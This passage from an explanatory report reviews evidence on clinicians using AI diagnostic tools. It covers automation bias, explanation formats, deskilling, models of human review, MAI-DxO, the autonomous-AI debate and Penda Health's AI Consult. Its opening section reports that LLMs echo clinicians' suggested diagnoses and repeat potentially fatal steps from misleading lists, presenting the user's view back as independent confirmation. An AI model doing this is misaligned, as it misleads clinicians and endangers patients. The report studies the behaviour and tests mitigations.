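Clinicians also influence the advice they receive, because LLMs often incorporate the user's ideas into their answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026). They ran some models at several settings for how much reasoning to do before answering, for a total of 21 versions.

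Each version of the AI first analyzed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. An expert's list, which contained the right diagnosis, made the AI's list 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis. Some of this gain probably came from copying. A misleading list that omitted the right diagnosis made the AI 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the right diagnosis.

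Individual models varied widely around this average. With the misleading list, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 10.4 points with no extra reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. A hospital that chooses a faster, cheaper setting may therefore get a tool that is easier to mislead. Several of these models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

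The misleading lists also included potentially harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. Lopez and colleagues found that asking each model the same question 20 times, and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half the answers, cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. They also told three models explicitly that the clinician was uncertain, which recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert ones.

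A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may therefore get an answer that repeats their own view but looks like independent confirmation. Giving the model the facts without the suspected diagnosis would make its opinion more useful as a check. This may be harder with a tool connected to the EHR, because the chart may already contain the doctor's working diagnosis.

### Explanations

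An explanation is supposed to let the clinician check the advice before deciding whether to follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked unaided. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

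Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing only the AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and seeing a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either of these two differences could be due to chance.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors. Whether the explanation was right or wrong also had little effect on how often they followed the advice. These results make the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors less certain.

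More accurate advice may account for some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was correct, but lost it when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison is fairer but leaves out the cases where the format affected whether the AI was right.

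Persuasive AI explanations can also do harm. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a study of 111 novice medical students in which misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. The students' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

For image readers and risk scores, software often produces an explanation after the prediction, for example by highlighting the part of a scan that seems to have influenced the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that these explanations only approximate the model's calculation and that two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A highlighted area can still be useful if it prompts the radiologist to look at the image again, but it is less useful as evidence that the AI reasoned correctly.

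### Forming an opinion before seeing the advice

Clinicians could commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, this might help because they can then compare the AI's suggestion with the possibilities they have already thought of. If they see the suggestion first, they may never think of the alternatives.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared consulting AI before and after forming an opinion in a trial with 70 US physicians. One group could consult a customized version of GPT-4 from the start. The other answered first, then gave the AI their answers and received a comparison of the two opinions. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group did significantly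 better, by 8.9 points.

This result counts against making every clinician answer first, but the trial was not a clean test of independent opinions. The AI was told to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. In later simulations with cases from the trial, Lopez and colleagues found that at least three of the AI's diagnoses matched the clinician's in 79% of runs when the AI saw the clinician's list, compared with 8% when it did not. The AI may therefore have repeated the ideas of physicians in the answer-first group back to them.

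The trial also used a strong AI tool without planted errors, so physicians had few chances to benefit from resisting its advice. An experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, deliberately included wrong advice. Participants who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to copy its errors, and nearly all the advantage of judging first came from cases where the advice was wrong.

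Delaying advice can lead to more errors when the advice is right. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and some saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. Those who did not ask made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

Whether clinicians should answer first therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that answering first prevents ten errors in every 100 cases with wrong advice and adds two in every 100 cases with right advice. It would then reduce errors overall only if the tool were wrong more than about 17% of the time. A hospital with a very accurate tool might still want trainees to answer first for practice.

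### Accuracy figures and colored signals

Displaying how reliable each AI recommendation is could help clinicians decide which ones to check more carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI literacy. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT (here version 5.1), whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

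Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations, and a rating for each recommendation, averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown with a green, amber or red signal. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence that a change to the display can reduce the harm from wrong LLM advice. It does not show which cue helped, since the same physicians saw both. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have helped, because physicians cannot tell from a general accuracy figure which three recommendations are wrong.

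The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to detect with the rating. The researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. If several models share a gap in their training data, they could agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the clinician would see a green light beside it. A hospital would need to test such signals on the AI's own errors before relying on them.

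### One recommendation or several options

Designers can also give clinicians more freedom by showing several options instead of one recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would protect critical care physicians from bad advice.

Their AI tool advised on how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each patient, it found the 100 most similar cases in its database, grouped them by treatment and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. In records from 6,928 past patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. But this advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments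 differed widely.

The researchers chose six complex cases for an experiment with 228 US physicians, which ran from October to December 2025. Each physician treated between four and six of these patients on paper, with AI advice for all but one. They saw the advice in one of three formats, assigned at random:

- the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death
- two or three low-risk treatments to consider
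- between one and three high-risk treatments to avoid

Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the AI's advice, rated every possible treatment for each patient. A decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a treatment with the highest rating.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
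| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the list of options to avoid. They did not do significantly better with any format than they did unaided, although the single recommendation came close (P = 0.077). Physicians given the single recommendation also did much better than if they had always followed it, which would have been optimal less than a third of the time.

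Physicians responded partly by changing the recommendation, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". For example, a physician might accept the suggested amount of fluid but choose a different vasopressor plan. When the advice was poor, 39% of physicians with a single recommendation chose a plan one step away from it, compared with 26% of unaided physicians. In these cases, plans one step away were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. When the advice was good, physicians with a recommendation chose plans one step away less often than unaided physicians did. An EHR that logs only "accepted" or "overridden" could miss this adaptation by recording an improved version of the AI's plan as a rejection.

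Physicians still showed automation bias when given a single recommendation. They chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when unaided, and were not clearly less likely to choose it when the recommendation was poor.

Physicians shown options to consider picked a listed treatment more often, whether the list was good or poor, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to work better because they left more room to reason. Some physicians found it frustrating to see conflicting treatments presented with similar confidence. The options to avoid steered physicians away from good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed, and 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

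Sivaraman and colleagues suggest this happened because physicians spent effort interpreting the lists that they could have spent on the patient. A single recommendation is quick to read and gives a physician who disagrees with it one specific plan to examine and adjust. The evidence for this is thin, since only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, though five of them had seen a single recommendation. But the explanation fits Spitzer and colleagues' finding that when GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed it at least 63% of the time, about twice as often as those who saw the other formats.

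The experiment covered only complex cases, most participants were academic physicians, and the experts' ratings are an imperfect substitute for whether patients would have survived. Even so, the physicians given lists were no better at telling good advice from bad, which suggests that offering clinicians more options does not necessarily give them more control.

### What happens to clinicians' own skills

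Deskilling means losing a skill by relying on a tool to do the task. It matters when the tool is unavailable, and it also affects oversight, because a clinician who can no longer do the task well may be less able to notice the AI's errors.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers had introduced AI that points out possible polyps, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed by 19 experienced doctors.

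The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and reports that the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study did not assign colonoscopies to AI at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. For example, once the AI was available, doctors might have kept it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

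Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial, published in June 2026, found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. These are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
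| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among individual doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. They cite research showing that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when the software is on. A habit like that might carry over to the next patient without AI but disappear after a few weeks of working unaided.

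The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The trial lasted long enough for them to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a decline caused by the AI. It also counted only larger polyps, whereas many of the extra polyps found with AI are small. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found that detection without AI did not decline after hospitals introduced it, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning could have affected that result too.

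Even if the Polish decline was real, patients could still benefit overall. In a trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital with both that gain and the Polish loss would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. However, studies of routine practice have found less benefit for experienced doctors, and without the gain, any loss of skill would leave their patients worse off.

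### Preserving skills

Doctors worry about deskilling, especially for trainees. According to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88% are at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills because of AI, and 70% are very or somewhat concerned about today's medical students and residents. In *AI made me a better doctor. It’s made medicine students worse*, Bedard writes that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do and uses AI mainly to keep up with facts, while her students have not yet had the chance to build that mastery.

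In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors were also the ones who benefited from AI. Pedersen and colleagues therefore recommend giving it to trainees and early-career doctors first. Trainees might miss polyps if a hospital withheld AI to protect their learning, but a hospital that always provided AI would not know how well they could work alone.

Some health leaders think the concern about AI making doctors less skilled will pass. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says the technology improved over the next 15 to 20 years until surgeons could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. Eric Poon of Duke Health is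 less sure, and says staff are already uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable. He wants hospitals to decide which skills clinicians need to keep.

Chehade's comparison works best for skills that a tool makes unnecessary. It is weaker for diagnosis if hospitals still rely on clinicians to catch the AI's errors, because catching them requires the same skill that the AI replaces.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At Banner Health, a US health system, every AI tool goes through a review before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

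*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, though nobody has yet shown that such audits would make care safer. For colonoscopy, a hospital could schedule some sessions with the software off and compare detection rates over time. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change of five percentage points, so an audit could reveal a decline across a large department but would reveal little about one doctor who had done 50 procedures unaided.

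## Whether adding a clinician improves on AI alone

A clinician who reviews an AI tool's answers will correct some of its errors and change some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Review makes the final answers more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which becomes harder as the tool makes fewer errors.

### A simple model of review

The numbers in this model are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose an AI tool is right with probability *a*. A clinician reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the tool's errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. The final accuracy is then:

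*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers the correct answers the clinician keeps, and the second covers the errors the clinician fixes. Review helps only if the clinician fixes more answers than they make wrong, so *c*/*w* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*).

| AI accuracy (*a*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct answers spoiled (*w*) | Fixed per 1,000 cases | Spoiled per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
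|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% |
| 98% | 30% | 2% | 6 | about 20 | 96.6% |

If a tool is right 90% of the time, adding a clinician improves accuracy only if the share of the tool's errors they correct is more than nine times the share of its correct answers they wrongly change. If the tool is right 98% of the time, the first share must be more than 49 times the second. A clinician who corrects 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct answers would therefore improve on the weaker tool's accuracy but reduce the stronger one's. To improve on the stronger tool, they could wrongly change no more than about six in every 1,000 correct answers.

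The model treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but some are worse than others. In the last row, review would still reduce harm if the errors the clinician removed were, on average, more than about 3.3 times as harmful as the ones they added. A pharmacist who checks only for dangerous drug combinations might meet that threshold.

The two rates also tend to move together, because automation bias lowers both and algorithm aversion raises both. If a clinician approves everything, both rates are zero, so the review does no damage but wastes time and gives false reassurance.

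### Experiments on people, AI and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

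| Comparison | Hedges' *g* for the combination |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| Against people alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Against AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone outperformed people, combining the two usually did worse than the AI alone. One team in the review tested the same design on several tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. For identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

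The results varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers rather than clinicians. The cutoff date also excludes nearly all research on today's LLM assistants. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the AI and the person in advance. Their average result was positive but could be due to chance.

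The participants also had little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants saw AI explanations but not the right answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they saw both, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although that estimate is uncertain. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

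Doctors get feedback on only some of their decisions. A doctor who removes a polyp gets a pathology report, but an emergency physician who sends a patient home may never learn what was wrong. A hospital could test Berger and colleagues' idea by telling clinicians what happened to the patients for whom they rejected the AI's advice.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This is a weaker finding than the −0.54 above because it is also consistent with physicians making no difference.

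### Combinations that beat both

In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single AI recommendation outscored both the AI alone and unaided physicians, although the gain over unaided physicians could be due to chance. This result fits the meta-analysis, since the AI alone did worse than unaided physicians on these deliberately complex cases.

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of one clinician and one LLM were more accurate than those of either alone. Ensembles of medical students and LLMs also outperformed individual clinicians and groups of clinicians. An ensemble pools diagnoses that the clinician and the LLM make separately, so the clinician does not edit the LLM's answer. Pooling can rank a diagnosis higher when both list it and give less weight to a mistake that only one of them makes.

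Pooling a clinician's diagnosis with an AI's works best when the two make different mistakes, which is less likely if the clinician has already read the AI's answer. A hospital would therefore need to collect the clinician's diagnosis first and let a formula combine the two into a final ranking. That might improve accuracy, but the clinician would no longer make the final decision.

### From GPT-4 to MAI-DxO

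*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial of LLM help with diagnosis, but it is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

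In a study by Goh and colleagues, physicians' typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly, using a prompt they had refined through repeated testing. The physicians wrote their own questions to the chatbot and were not reviewing the answers that scored 92%, so the gap is not clear evidence that they held back a better AI. The researchers suggest that the difference in prompting may explain GPT-4's higher score when it worked alone.

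The later trial, in which physicians consulted a customized GPT-4 before or after forming their own opinion, supports that explanation. Both groups scored higher than the 75% achieved by physicians using conventional resources, and did about as well as the AI alone. Better design had closed the gap with the AI, but the physicians still did not measurably improve on its accuracy.

Newer systems have a much larger lead over unaided physicians. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced MAI-DxO's benchmark, which turns published cases into step-by-step encounters. The AI or the physician starts with a brief description and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

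Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports these scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

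The physicians worked individually. The comparison did not include the specialists or teams who would usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy on the hard cases came from the underlying model, since GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9%. Coordinating several agents added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400.

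The emergency cases are more relevant to everyday care. When an AI is right 80.3% of the time, review helps only if the share of its wrong answers that clinicians correct is more than about four times the share of its right answers that they change to wrong ones. Physicians who correctly diagnose fewer than half of such cases might struggle to do this. But these scores compare the AI with physicians working without it, so they do not show how many of its errors a reviewer would catch.

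### What simulated cases leave out

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) points out that most studies comparing physicians with AI use simulated cases and do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. The MAI-DxO emergency cases, for example, came from real patients' records, but only from patients who were admitted to the hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When a record did not contain the answer to a question, the software could generate one, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. Clinicians who checked 71 of the cases corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so the answer key was unreliable in places.

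Scoring can also favor AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written scenarios, then revised them after reading advice from Google's Gemini. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The revisions raised the rating of 25.5% of the plans and lowered it for 3.0%. Gemini models alone scored between 71.6% and 83.1% on a larger set of scenarios from the same source, so the physicians with AI probably did no better than the AI would have done alone.

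Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, caution that the study does not test whether AI outperforms physicians. More than half the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care outside the physicians' usual work. Doctors also write short notes, spread tests over several visits and avoid referrals that are unlikely to help, whereas an LLM can list every textbook test. Scoring that penalizes omissions more than unnecessary tests favors the longer list. In real care, a pharmacist or a follow-up visit may catch what a doctor's first plan left out.

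Written cases also remove one of the clinician's main advantages as a reviewer, because the clinician reads the same text as the AI and can contribute only better reasoning about it. At a bedside, a doctor might notice that the patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets. Simulations may therefore underestimate how many AI errors clinicians would correct. But physicians in the GPT-4 trial spent about nine minutes on each case, which may be more time than a busy clinician has to check one AI recommendation.

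A Spanish study came closer to a real visit by using spoken conversations with simulated patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 consultations, some with an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the right one appeared on 74.6% of lists with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, employs at least one of the researchers.

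When the AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference could be due to chance. But even without seeing the suggestion, doctors often made the AI's mistake in these difficult cases, and reviewers are unlikely to correct an error they would have made themselves.

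### The case for autonomous AI

In the August 2026 *JAMA* article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. They rejected Wachter's prediction that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

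They argue that LLMs already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly while physicians are at risk of deskilling. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a human in or on the loop is likely to make the AI's performance worse. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

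Much of their evidence concerns diagnosis. In one study that Medical Economics describes, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians who reviewed 302 of those cases. They also cite an earlier test of MAI-DxO, which was right about four times as often as physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the *Science* study, where physicians could use references, MAI-DxO was right 2.3 times as often as they were on the hard cases.

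A 2023 randomized trial in people with type 2 diabetes gives the argument some support. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care. But insulin dosing has a measurable target, and regular blood sugar readings show whether a change has worked, while few diagnostic decisions offer such quick feedback.

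The claim that human review will make AI worse rests largely on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which people almost always had the final say. The meta-analysis is good evidence against asking a generalist to decide every case again after a more accurate AI has answered. It is weaker evidence against letting clinicians step in only when they know something the AI does not, since they would rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

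Emanuel and his co-authors also use chess as a precedent. By 2017, computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the position, and the rules determine who has won. A medical AI may lack an important fact about the patient, and two patients with the same disease may want different things from treatment.

The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that LLMs remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI. It also accepts that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. Two of its authors have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to give more weight to independent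 evidence, though they do not refute the argument.

The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Such a preference may be a good reason to offer patients a choice, but it does not address the claim about accuracy.

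In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that better performance on measurable steps does not guarantee healthier patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Claims that clinician review makes care safer also need evidence from patients' outcomes.

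### Accuracy and accountability

In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians who worked on the GPT-4 trial, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that clinicians must still take responsibility for what happens next, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Parsons reports no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

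Parsons and Rodman base their argument on the difference between diagnosis and management. Even if an AI correctly estimates that a nodule has a 10% chance of being cancer, whether the patient should have a biopsy also depends on how the patient weighs the risks. They add that guidelines draw on trials whose participants often differ from real patients, so departing from the "technically correct answer" is often good medicine.

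This exposes a weakness in the *JAMA* argument. One of its five tasks is prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and a doctor who departs from a guideline for good reason would score badly on it. The review model has the same limitation, because it can count corrected and spoiled answers only when a question has a right answer. It applies to whether the nodule is cancer, but not to how much risk the patient should accept.

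However, weighing values does not necessarily require a clinician. The values are mainly the patient's, and doctors can misjudge them. An AI tool could ask what the patient fears most, explain the options and let the patient choose. Parsons and Rodman's case for keeping clinicians therefore depends more on accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They argue that a person who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider how to preserve their relationship if things go badly.

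Having something to lose can also distort a doctor's judgement, as fear of liability could in the thyroid case. Clinicians who feel responsible for every answer may override the AI more often, including when it is right. If that lowers accuracy, accountability harms patients' health, and its benefits would have to be large enough to justify the harm.

Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs 100 AI treatment plans an hour would not meet this condition, even if the doctor were legally responsible for all of them.

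A clinician could meet that condition without redoing every diagnosis. They might accept a highly accurate AI's diagnosis unless they had information it lacked, and use the time saved to discuss treatment with the patient. But if the diagnosis was wrong, the clinician would be responsible for a decision that the hospital had encouraged them to leave to the software.

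## Two ways to arrange review: AI checks the clinician, or the clinician approves the AI

In most of the experiments described so far, a clinician read an AI tool's answer and decided what to do with it. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians decide first and a tool called AI Consult checks their work. Google has tested an arrangement closer to the usual one. Its g-AMIE system interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which a physician must approve before the patient sees them. Both arrangements leave the final decision with a clinician, but they use the clinician's time and knowledge differently.

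### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Clinical officers treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

AI Consult runs inside the clinics' EHR. When the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the examination notes, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The reply takes less than three seconds on average and appears in one of three forms:

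- a green tick, if the model finds no problem
- a yellow bell, which the officer can open or ignore
- a red pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing

The officer can then change the record or leave it alone. A change triggers another check.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda revised the design several times. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda loosened the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It added the green tick because officers were waiting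 to see whether a warning was coming.

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a case where the tool helped. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

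### Fewer errors, once officers acted on the alerts

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

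| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the first month | Visits needed to avoid one error, after the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Penda found that officers were often leaving red alerts unresolved. It tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had made almost no difference to this rate.

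Penda responded by appointing respected officers in each clinic to promote the tool, coaching officers individually, and telling them how their left-in-red rate ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to about 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. During the first month Penda also fixed delays that had made alerts arrive too late to be useful, so coaching was not the only change.

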